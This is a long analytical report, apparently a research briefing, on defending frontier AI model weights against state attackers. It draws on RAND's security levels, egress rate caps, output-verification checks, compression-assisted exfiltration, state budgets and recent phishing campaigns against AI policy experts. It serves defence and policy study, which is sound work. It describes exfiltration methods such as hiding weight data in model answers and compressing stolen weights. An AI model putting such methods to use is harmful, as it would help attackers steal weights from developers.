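# Can Frontier AI Developers Defend Model Weights Against Top-Tier State Attackers?

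## What does it mean to defend model weights against a top state?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text, until those predictions are good. All of the model's abilities, from writing software to explaining chemistry, depend on the resulting weights. The developer stores them in one or more files, which total terabytes for frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time).

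A copy is worth stealing because making the weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimates that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are old, but they show the rough size of the gap.

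The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. A model of this size runs on servers full of specialised chips, which a state or a large company has and a hobbyist usually does not. RAND does not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because many engineers have to know it, it is short enough to memorise, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. With the computing power and the architecture, the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or any monitoring.

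*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how, meaning the techniques developers use to build and improve their models. A thief can run stolen weights at once and retrain them for other purposes without doing any research. Stolen know-how helps with every later model, but only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to train one. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but mostly they give the thief the model as it was on the day it was copied.

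### Theft, distillation and open weights

A rival can reproduce part of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model a very large number of questions, which can go through the ordinary customer interface, and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model has different weights but imitates some of what the original does.

RAND includes distillation among the routes to a model's weights, since its study covers "mimicry" as well as theft. The two are better considered separately when asking whether a developer can protect its weights, because they give an attacker different things. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei holds that distillation cannot give China capabilities equal to the American ones, but can bring its best models to within a few months of them. (Amodei wants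 a ban on industrial-scale distillation, so he has an interest in this estimate.) A thief who copies the weights has the same model, with no such lag. A developer could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose a good part of its lead to distillation.

Theft here means that someone outside the developer's control obtains a working copy of the weights. A spy who secretly uses the model on the developer's own machines without copying it also does harm, but that is a different kind of breach and needs some different defences.

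The question doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, because guarding one copy of a file protects nothing once anyone can download it. Users of such a model need only the computing power to run it, as Amodei says in the Hindustan Times account, and a thief wants to be in the same position with a closed model. Accidental release is just as final. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

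### The RAND framework

Whether a defence is good enough depends on the attacker. The common vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND's 2024 study, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in senior security posts, and another four had previously worked at such companies. Six were information-security specialists in national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats, meaning people who misuse legitimate access.

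From the interviews and the literature RAND drew up 38 attack vectors, distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
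- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks, which reach the target through what it buys from others
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted employees.

The study team listed an attack vector if they found a real case of its use. Without one, they could still list it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

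The framework sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
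| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
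| OC4 | 100, experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same kinds of state resources | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations of the top cyber-capable institutions |

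OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the routine operations of many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give the highest priority. Each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it, so an OC5 team can also use phishing emails, and presumably will if they are enough.

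RAND's wording is weaker for the highest level, SL5. Up to SL4, the system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5 it is enough that one could plausibly claim it thwarts most of its attackers' operations. The levels also describe results. For each level, RAND lists the measures it estimates are the minimum that would achieve the result, and it stresses that the lists are neither a standard nor a compliance regime. A company could carry out every measure on the SL4 list and still not be secure against OC4.

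The definitions are conventions and only need to be clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them unchanged two years later. The estimates of what attackers can do are less certain, because they rest on structured expert opinion. Experts scored each vector for each class of attacker, saw the tentative results, and debated them in workshops, though most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter here. Their views on stopping the strongest attackers ranged from the claim that the SL3 measures suffice against everyone to the claim that nothing ever will. RAND thinks its estimates of the threat may well be too low, since the public hears of only a fraction of the operations that capable states run.

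### From standard operations to top priorities

The step from SL4 to SL5 is easy to underrate because the same agency may be behind both kinds of attack. The difference is how badly it wants the weights. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. An OC5 operation has ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as an OC4 operation, and even the most advanced states run very few.

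The feasibility scores in RAND's table give some idea of how much the extra effort helps an attacker. They run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (above 80%). Between OC4 and OC5, most of the 38 scores rise by one point or stay the same, and six rise by two. Scores go from 2 to 4 for reaching into an air-gapped network (one physically separated from all outside networks) and for an armed break-in. They go from 3 to 5 for getting past physical access controls, planting a job candidate, exploiting leverage over the organisation, and using access that the organisation has approved. Ordinary software attacks account for little of the increase, because an OC4 team already does well at them.

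The experts who gave these numbers were mostly asked to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defences, and success meant getting closer to the weights, not obtaining them. The numbers therefore show where a top-priority operation differs from a standard one, but not how likely it would be to beat a well-defended developer.

That developer cannot observe how highly a foreign intelligence service ranks it as a target. SL4 is adequate as long as the leading states have more pressing targets, but a model is likely to become a higher priority as it becomes more useful for weapons or intelligence work. Even SL4 is some way off. Security reviews placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third level of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve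 SL5, which would require, among much else, keeping the weights on completely isolated networks.

### A probability, a period and an attacker

"Likely" and "most" are imprecise, and RAND doesn't estimate the probability that a system at a given level will hold. It defines the levels by the kind of operation they stop and doesn't specify how long they must keep stopping it. Repeated attempts matter, though, as the study notes about its feasibility scores. If a defence stops each operation with probability *p*, and *n* operations are independent, it stops all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per operation, the chance of stopping five in a row is 59%, and the chance of stopping ten is 35%. This is only a rough guide because real operations are not independent, since both attackers and defenders learn from a failure.

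A definition proposed in online debate about AI safety fills the gaps. It counts security as good enough if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. "Top-priority" here means among the three cyber operations that China ranks highest in a given year, which is roughly OC5. The definition excludes an effort that ranks among the top three aims of the entire Chinese state, on a par with Taiwan or the survival of the government. Such an effort could involve well over a thousand people and a billion dollars, and no level in the framework covers it.

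The attacker in this definition is foreign and acts in secret, as in most of RAND's analysis. Defending the weights is much harder if the developer's own government is prepared to take them within its own borders.

This standard is modest. If the risk is the same every year, an 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a 5 to 11% chance of losing them in any one year. Over ten years, the chance of keeping them falls to between 33 and 59%. If three equally capable states try independently, the two-year figure drops to between 51 and 73%. Two years may be long enough for a model that newer ones overtake in that time, because most of the need to protect it will have passed, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in the third year.

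"Never stolen by anyone" is a different standard, with no end date and no limit on who attacks or how hard. No defence of a file in use can meet this standard, because any constant yearly risk adds up to near-certain loss over enough years. Some of the disagreement about whether states can be kept out may come from people having different time periods in mind. Someone who says theft is inevitable and someone who says it is preventable can both be right if the first means that it will happen eventually and the second means that it can be prevented for two years.

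Not all of it does, though, since people also disagree about the two-year standard itself. At one extreme, some think no security measures can protect a file that a company uses every day from a state that has made stealing it a top priority. They would rather prepare for the aftermath of a theft than rely on a defence they expect to fail.

People at the other end of the debate think that even a top-priority operation has limits, and that a developer can make one likely to fail by isolating its weights and getting help from its government's security services. They concede that nobody has yet built such a defence, and want the work to begin years before anyone needs it.

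## Are model weights easier or harder to protect than other secrets?

Most secrets that security teams protect, such as passwords, encryption keys and documents, are small and easy to copy. Model weights are enormous files, which helps the defender. But the attacker benefits from the fact that the developer makes money from the weights only while they are in use, around the clock and for customers it doesn't know. How much their size protects them depends on how the developer manages this constant use.

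### What helps the defender

A terabyte of model weights is too large to memorise or photograph off a screen. Copying it takes time and generates traffic that the developer can measure, and the thief has to stay undetected until the copy is almost complete, because they need nearly all of it. Someone who steals half of a password database can use every account in that half, but half of a model's weights will not do half of the model's work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one.

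Few people need to read the weights file itself, because customers and most employees need only the model's answers. RAND concludes that most uses do not require free access to the weights, so a developer can put them behind a copy-resistant interface, a program that takes in a question, runs the model and returns the answer, but has no command for releasing the file. RAND recommends such interfaces for SL3, with simple code and as little outside software as possible. For SL4 it adds specialised hardware for all external interfaces. For SL5 it recommends developing something like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a cryptographic key to sign or decrypt messages without ever releasing the key. The new device would use the weights to run the model without ever releasing them.

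RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A good interface makes the choice easier by letting people work with a model they cannot copy, but some jobs still need the weights themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, lists training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into a model's internal workings among these jobs.

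Model weights also lose value as newer models appear. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the theft is complete. Slowing an attacker down is therefore useful even if the theft eventually succeeds, at least where the developer's main worry is losing its lead over rivals.

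### What helps the attacker

A government can keep a weapon design in a vault until an engineer needs it, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights loaded on machines that customers can reach over the internet. Those machines must constantly send data out. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day.

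In *Security*, a talk about her work co-leading the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer can still serve a model at SL5. The group's 2026 draft standard does not answer this question. It forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world, and is meant mainly for developers whose best models do research inside the company. The most valuable models may well be used that way in a few years, but the standard offers little to a developer that wants to defend a model it already sells.

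Constant use also means that the weights exist unencrypted somewhere. A developer can encrypt them in storage and on the way to the chips, but the chips have to decrypt them to use them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The technique was not ready for production in mid-2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. One was that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

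Developers also have to protect many copies of the weights, because serving millions of people takes many servers, often in several data centres, and each group of servers needs a copy. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. A thief needs to breach only the least secure of these. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Where other companies host a model, the developer also depends on their security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out security requirements for the company's partners, including code review by more than one person, protection against insiders and penetration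 tests.

A thief who has the chips and the architecture can run stolen model weights immediately, whereas drawings of a weapon leave out much of the hands-on skill needed to build it.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because model weights are large files, a developer can protect them with an output-rate limit. The developer keeps the weights, and the machines that need them, in an isolated area with as few exits as possible, and caps the rate at which data can leave slightly above what legitimate answers require. Separate hardware enforces the cap, so an intruder who has taken over the servers cannot raise it. The intruder then has to send the file out slowly, which gives the developer more time to notice.

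A 2-terabyte file, for example, contains 16 trillion bits. Dividing that number by the cap gives the minimum time needed to transfer the file out. The table also includes a file one-sixteenth that size and a 256-bit cryptographic key.

| Cap on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 125 gigabytes | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
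| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | Just under 3 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | Under 12 days | Under a thousandth of a second |

An attacker copying the weights out at 10 gigabits a second could finish before anyone has read the first alert, whereas at 1 megabit a second the copying would take half a year, giving the security team that long to find the intruder.

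A cap on outgoing data also limits customer traffic, which uses the same connections. Suppose a service sends out a million tokens a second, at 2 bytes each. That is 2 megabytes, or 16 megabits, a second, which adds up to 2 terabytes in less than 12 days. A cap of 1 megabit a second would block fifteen-sixteenths of that traffic. The developer can't set the cap below its legitimate traffic, so in this example the cap alone can't guarantee that stealing 2 terabytes would take more than about 12 days.

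Images and speech make the problem worse because they contain much more data than text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives one image a day on top of ten pages of text takes in about 50 times as much data as one who receives only the text. Half an hour of speech a day raises the figure to about 1,000 times. A developer can partly avoid this by having the protected machines send out only text, which other machines without access to the main weights then turn into images or speech. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area, and combining results inside that area so that less data has to leave.

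Spreading the service over many sites lowers the cap that each site needs, but it doesn't necessarily slow an attacker, because the speed of the theft depends on the combined capacity of all the exits the attacker controls. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers takes a different ten-thousandth of the file from each.

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The developer also sometimes has to move the weights between buildings, and each exception to the cap gives a thief an opportunity. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each protected area to a single facility and having staff carry larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may rule out training a model across several distant sites.

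RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views have some support, because how well a limit works depends on the size of the weight file relative to the traffic the model needs to send out. A company can set a very tight limit on a model used internally by a few hundred researchers, but a popular public service must allow much more traffic.

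### Checking what leaves

Since ordinary traffic could carry the whole file out in 12 days, the developer also has to inspect what the traffic contains. An intruder who sent customers raw weights instead of answers would soon be noticed, but one who hid data inside normal-looking answers would be harder to deal with.

Filters for strange-looking text stop clumsy attempts to hide data in a model's answers, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to evade them. They propose recomputing the answers on a separate, trusted machine. If the developer fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, the same question should produce almost the same answer on both machines, so a difference is suspicious. But small differences in how computers do arithmetic sometimes change a word, and an intruder can hide a little data in that variation.

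Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models. For one with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), it cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing a theft by a factor of at least 200. A one-terabyte model that an attacker could otherwise smuggle out in ordinary traffic in about a day would take more than 200 days. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such checks can limit the channel but not remove it, and that leaks too slow to be much use for stealing weights can still expose a small secret.

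If the same factor applied to the service in the example, 12 days would become more than six years. This estimate is optimistic because the tests used models much smaller than those at the frontier, and the method works only if the intruder has not also compromised the trusted machine, which is hard to ensure against a leading intelligence service.

### Smaller files

These times assume that the thief copies the file without compressing it. Developers compress models to make them less expensive to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much more heavily and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. This wouldn't work for a cryptographic key, which is useless if even one digit is wrong.

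Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. In their main test, they compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of the usual 16 bits (the paper rounds this up to 16-fold compression). After further training to repair the damage, the model scored 54.9% on a standard test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. For a 7-billion-parameter model, compression to about a tenth of the original size, with a twentieth as much repair training, lowered the score from 70.5% to 48.5%. The evidence for ratios near 100 is weaker still, because the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals but did not fully test whether that model still worked.

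Even the lower figure, sixteenfold compression, would shorten the six years in the example to less than five months. The thief would first have to compress the weights on the developer's machines, which might give the intrusion away, and Brown and colleagues don't account for that in their estimates. They also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but gained only 3 to 10%.

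Developers reduce the size advantage when they make models smaller to save money. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. If a smaller model becomes as capable as today's largest, its file will take proportionately less time to transfer out over the same connection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limit their hardware cap to cases where the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. In other cases, the developer needs different controls.

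### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for Claude Opus 4. When it released the model in May 2025, it singled out limits on outgoing data as one of the less conventional controls, writing that such limits "can leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough, over time, to make it very difficult for an attacker to get the weights out before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that tight. Working on the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, and Anthropic said this work had improved detection. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks.

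Anthropic introduced two-party control alongside the limits. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

None of this was a claim about top-tier states. The standard Anthropic was trying to meet explicitly excluded nation-state attackers and insiders working for them. More recent evidence is indirect. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both papers on checking outputs, so the company has at least taken part in research on the method. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Neither fact shows that either company uses these measures in its products.

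### Weights beside other secrets

| Secret | Rough size | How it does its job | What a thief still needs | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Behind an interface that sends out a lot of data | Powerful chips and the architecture | The owner cannot cancel the copy, but newer models overtake it |
| Password database | Megabytes to gigabytes | Behind an interface that accepts or rejects a login | Time to crack the passwords, if the owner stored them scrambled | The owner can reset the passwords |
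| Cryptographic key | Tens to thousands of bytes | Inside a device that need not release it | Access to something that trusts the key | The owner can replace the key after discovering the theft |
| Source code | Megabytes to gigabytes, though the vital part may be a few lines | Programmers have to read it | The skill and equipment to use it | The owner cannot cancel the copy, which ages as the code changes |
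| Weapon design | A set of documents, or facts that fit in someone's head | Engineers have to read it, but it can stay offline | Materials, factories and hands-on skill | The owner cannot cancel the copy, which may stay useful for decades |

Weights are the hardest of the five secrets to exfiltrate. No usable cap on outbound data would delay the theft of a key by even a second, and a cap protects research ideas little better. Thiergart considers research ideas much harder to secure than weights because they can be as short as a couple of lines of code.

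The owner of a stolen key can replace it, and a state that steals a weapon design may still be years from having the weapon, but a state that steals model weights and has enough chips can start using them almost at once. A developer therefore has more reason than most owners of secrets to spend its money on preventing theft.

Developers also rely on keys to encrypt the stored weights and to control who may log in, and states have stolen keys from well-defended companies. Someone with the right key might reach the weights and decrypt them, but would still have to move terabytes past the cap. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still holds after an intruder has got past the other defences unnoticed.

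## What can a top state spend on one target?

Criminal hackers have to make a profit, which limits what they can spend on any one victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a small ransomware group at the OC3 level as about ten people with around $1 million, seeking an average ransom of about $100,000. Such a group can't afford to spend a year on one difficult company. An intelligence service doesn't need to earn its money back, and RAND's definition of an OC5 operation allows for up to 1,000 people and $1 billion.

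### What a state has that a gang lacks

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for any attacker up to OC3, but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Some of the difference is scale. A skilled criminal group may find or buy a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor. RAND lists access to zero-days "at scale" as a separate attack vector, since an attacker with a stock of them can switch to another when a vendor fixes one. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible such access is.

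An OC5 operation also has teams that tailor their research to a single organisation. They can buy the same equipment as the developer and practise on it for months. RAND advises developers aiming for SL3 or higher to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying a system than the people who built it have.

A state can also draw on resources that have little to do with hacking. It can plant or bribe employees, break into buildings and tap cables. It can order firms within its borders to help, including firms that sell parts or services to a developer abroad. Its officers can do all this without fear of arrest at home.

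States can also wait. In June 2026 Google reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls UNC6508 had stolen data from American and Canadian research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the group broke in through servers running REDCap, a web application for surveys and databases, and stole login details. It then set up automatic forwarding of any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms, which it could largely leave to run. None of this obviously needed OC5 resources, so a top-priority operation could presumably wait at least as long.

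### The public figures

No state publishes the cost of its most important operations. RAND infers the general scale from four sets of figures, all of them old.

| Figure | Date | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies | 2011 | Gives no cost or size for any operation |
| At least $3.7 billion for US Defense Department cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training | 2020 | Covers one department and does not separate attack from defence |
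| More than 175,000 hackers working for China | 2023 | Implied by the FBI director's testimony to Congress; not a headcount |
| $400 million to $800 million for North Korean cyber operations | 2015 | An allegation, based on a supposed 10 to 20% share of the military budget |

The Chinese figure depends on who counts as a hacker. Some of the work goes to private contractors. SecurityWeek reports that a group known as TA415 operates as a company called Chengdu 404 Network Technology. The 175,000 people could staff 175 OC5 operations at once if they all had the necessary skills, but probably only a small fraction do.

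The budgets are more useful for judging what a state can afford. Suppose an OC5 operation costs $1 billion spread evenly over four years, or $250 million a year. That would be about 7% of the American figure for cyber operations, so the United States could pay for several at a time, though not for dozens. The same operation would take from about a third to nearly two-thirds of North Korea's alleged budget. This fits RAND's view that such operations are rare.

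The $1 billion ceiling is an expert judgement, and there are few known cases to check it against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers into financial tiers based on groups' actual spending. The tier from $50,000 to $1 million includes the September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 money. There is little evidence about the most expensive operations, because they are rare and outsiders have trouble reconstructing how they were funded.

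### Why the price of one exploit misleads

Security teams often estimate how safe a system is by adding up the prices of the exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) needed to break into it. RAND gives the example of an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that runs an attacker's code through the Chrome browser. A break-in that needed four exploits at that price would cost $2 million, which might seem enough to deter most attackers.

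That is the price for an attacker who starts with nothing. A major intelligence service has already built or bought many of its tools and can reuse them. When it considers another target, it needs to weigh only the marginal cost, which is the extra money that target requires. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service spends $10 million on a set of tools and then $100,000 in staff time on each target. Over 50 targets the average cost is $300,000, but adding the fifty-first costs only $100,000. In this example, the developer's estimate of $2 million is 20 times too high.

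Sharing between hacking teams further reduces the work needed to attack one target. In a survey of Chinese hacking groups' use of AI, Infosecurity Magazine describes a system in which teams share tools, intelligence and sometimes access to a network that one of them has already entered. A team assigned to attack an AI developer might therefore get access to one of the developer's suppliers from another team that had broken in for a different purpose.

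The argument is weaker where the developer's defences are unusual. A state can use an exploit for a common email system against thousands of organisations, but research into a custom-built device that limits outgoing data may be useful against only one. The state would then be paying the full cost of that research to attack a single target. Custom products have their own risks, though, and RAND warns companies with small security budgets that home-made tools are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

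### What limits a top state

Attackers risk losing a tool whenever they use it. If the developer detects an exploit and reports it, the vendor can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working against everyone who installs the update. An intelligence service that relies on the same flaw to read a foreign ministry's email could lose that access too. Each additional target adds to this risk, which the $100,000 of staff time doesn't include. The risk gives attackers a reason to try phishing and old flaws before using their best exploits. It also makes a developer known for catching intruders a riskier target, even if some intruders get in.

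Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year for pay and support, 1,000 people working for four years cost $1 billion, the entire budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation. Twenty new exploits at $500,000 each would add only 1%. No state can quickly hire hundreds of people who understand the low-level software of AI chips or who can recruit an agent inside a company, though AI may eventually do some of their work. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine that China has spent a decade building up its supply of hackers through training and competitions.

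Those specialists also have other work, so a state would assign them to an AI developer only if it valued that target more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chinese state groups mainly seek long-term access to government networks and critical infrastructure in countries such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Many experts think this access is partly meant to let China disrupt essential services in a war.

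The attacking state also risks a diplomatic crisis. Governments expect some spying through computer networks, but an armed raid on a data centre in another country would be far more serious. RAND asked its experts to allow for this by counting an attack as feasible only if the attacker would be willing to carry it out when it was necessary to get the weights. The experts still gave an armed break-in 4 out of 5 for OC5, which seems high for a raid on American soil in peacetime. A developer might reasonably worry more about bribery and planted employees, which a state can more easily deny.

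These constraints reduce the number of companies that a state can attack with full force, but they give much less protection to a company already at the top of the state's list.

### The cost of stealing compared with the cost of training

A smaller operation than RAND's maximum might employ 100 people for two years, which would cost $50 million on the same assumption about pay. Twenty new exploits would add $10 million. If agents, equipment and servers cost another $40 million, the total would be $100 million.

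*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the figure is $500 million, a state that cares only about saving money should attempt a $100 million theft if the chance of success is above 20%. An operation that cost the full $1 billion would cost more than it saved, even if it were certain to work.

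A top-priority effort succeeds 10 to 20% of the time against a developer that meets the two-year standard. At $1 billion per attempt, each success would cost an average of $5 billion to $10 billion, or 10 to 20 times the assumed cost of the model.

However, training costs are a poor guide to what the weights are worth to a state. A country that can't get enough advanced chips may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price. An operation that stays hidden can also take the next model, and the one after that, for little extra money. If a government thinks a model would give it an advantage in a war, it won't weigh the cost of theft against the cost of training. But a government that expects distillation to keep it within a few months of the leaders has less reason to commit its best people to stealing the weights.

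### Are states already targeting AI developers?

States are interested in AI research, but nobody has published evidence of an OC5 operation against a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

In February 2026 Google reported that it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, usually state-backed hackers who stay in a network for a long time) directly attack frontier models or generative AI products, though it had seen private companies frequently attempt distillation. On 8 September, however, Google reported that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The targets included AI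 companies and organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare.

Google's example of a state group was UNC6508, which forwarded researchers' emails and whose known victims are research institutions. Gizmodo also quotes Google's finding that the group is "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". Extortionists carried out the model thefts that Google described, and threatened to publish what they had taken unless the victims paid. Their victims included technology, healthcare and media companies, but Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't identify any of them as a frontier developer. The change since February is therefore smaller than it first appears, because spying on AI research is different from attacking a frontier model.

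In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security company Proofpoint describes how a Chinese-aligned hacking group it calls TA419 targeted people who work on AI policy. In several campaigns in July 2026, the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February they had posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted a think-tank analyst's views on the military use of Claude.

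Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes a first email that was a harmless invitation, for example to join an invented advisory committee. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page, which passed the victim's password and one-time code to the real Microsoft service, so the login worked. The page was built to capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, which would let the hackers open the account without logging in again.

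Proofpoint thinks the hackers were probably trying to learn about American AI policy, and its analyst Kelly told ITPro that the campaign extended the group's existing interest in defence and foreign policy. Proofpoint attributes the group to China based on its malware, infrastructure and choice of targets. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) notes that Beijing has long denied carrying out such operations. The campaign cost little by state standards, since the hackers adapted a free phishing tool. It is evidence of interest in AI, but not of an attempt to steal model weights.

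An earlier campaign came closer to a developer. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), Proofpoint reported in May 2024 that a Chinese-speaking group had sent emails designed to install malware to fewer than ten people, all with ties to one leading American AI organisation. ITPro's account of Proofpoint's findings includes OpenAI employees among the targets. The list was so short that the hackers presumably chose each person individually. Even so, many groups below OC5 can carry out this kind of phishing attempt.

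## How have states entered hardened government and military networks?

Nobody has documented a state stealing a frontier model's weights, so the evidence about what states can take from well-defended targets comes mainly from intrusions into the networks of governments, armed forces and the companies that serve them. People often call these networks hardened, meaning that their owners remove unnecessary access, restrict outside connections and monitor the access that remains. Only some of the networks that states have entered fit this description.

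### Networks cut off from the internet

Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that the US military's secret network, SIPRNet, and its top secret network, JWICS, had only minimal connections to the public internet in 2008. The Pentagon trusted this separation. Deputy defence secretary William Lynn later said, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", in remarks reproduced by CHDS, a homeland-security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

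The attack began when someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. A malicious program on the drive spread through both networks. According to the Associated Press (2010), Lynn wrote that it had established a "digital beachhead" from which data could flow to foreign servers, but no official has publicly identified a classified document that left this way. The public record also doesn't show how long the program had been there. According to later press accounts, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, noticed it in October 2008 because it was trying to contact its makers. The Pentagon's clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months, and the military banned thumb drives until February 2010.

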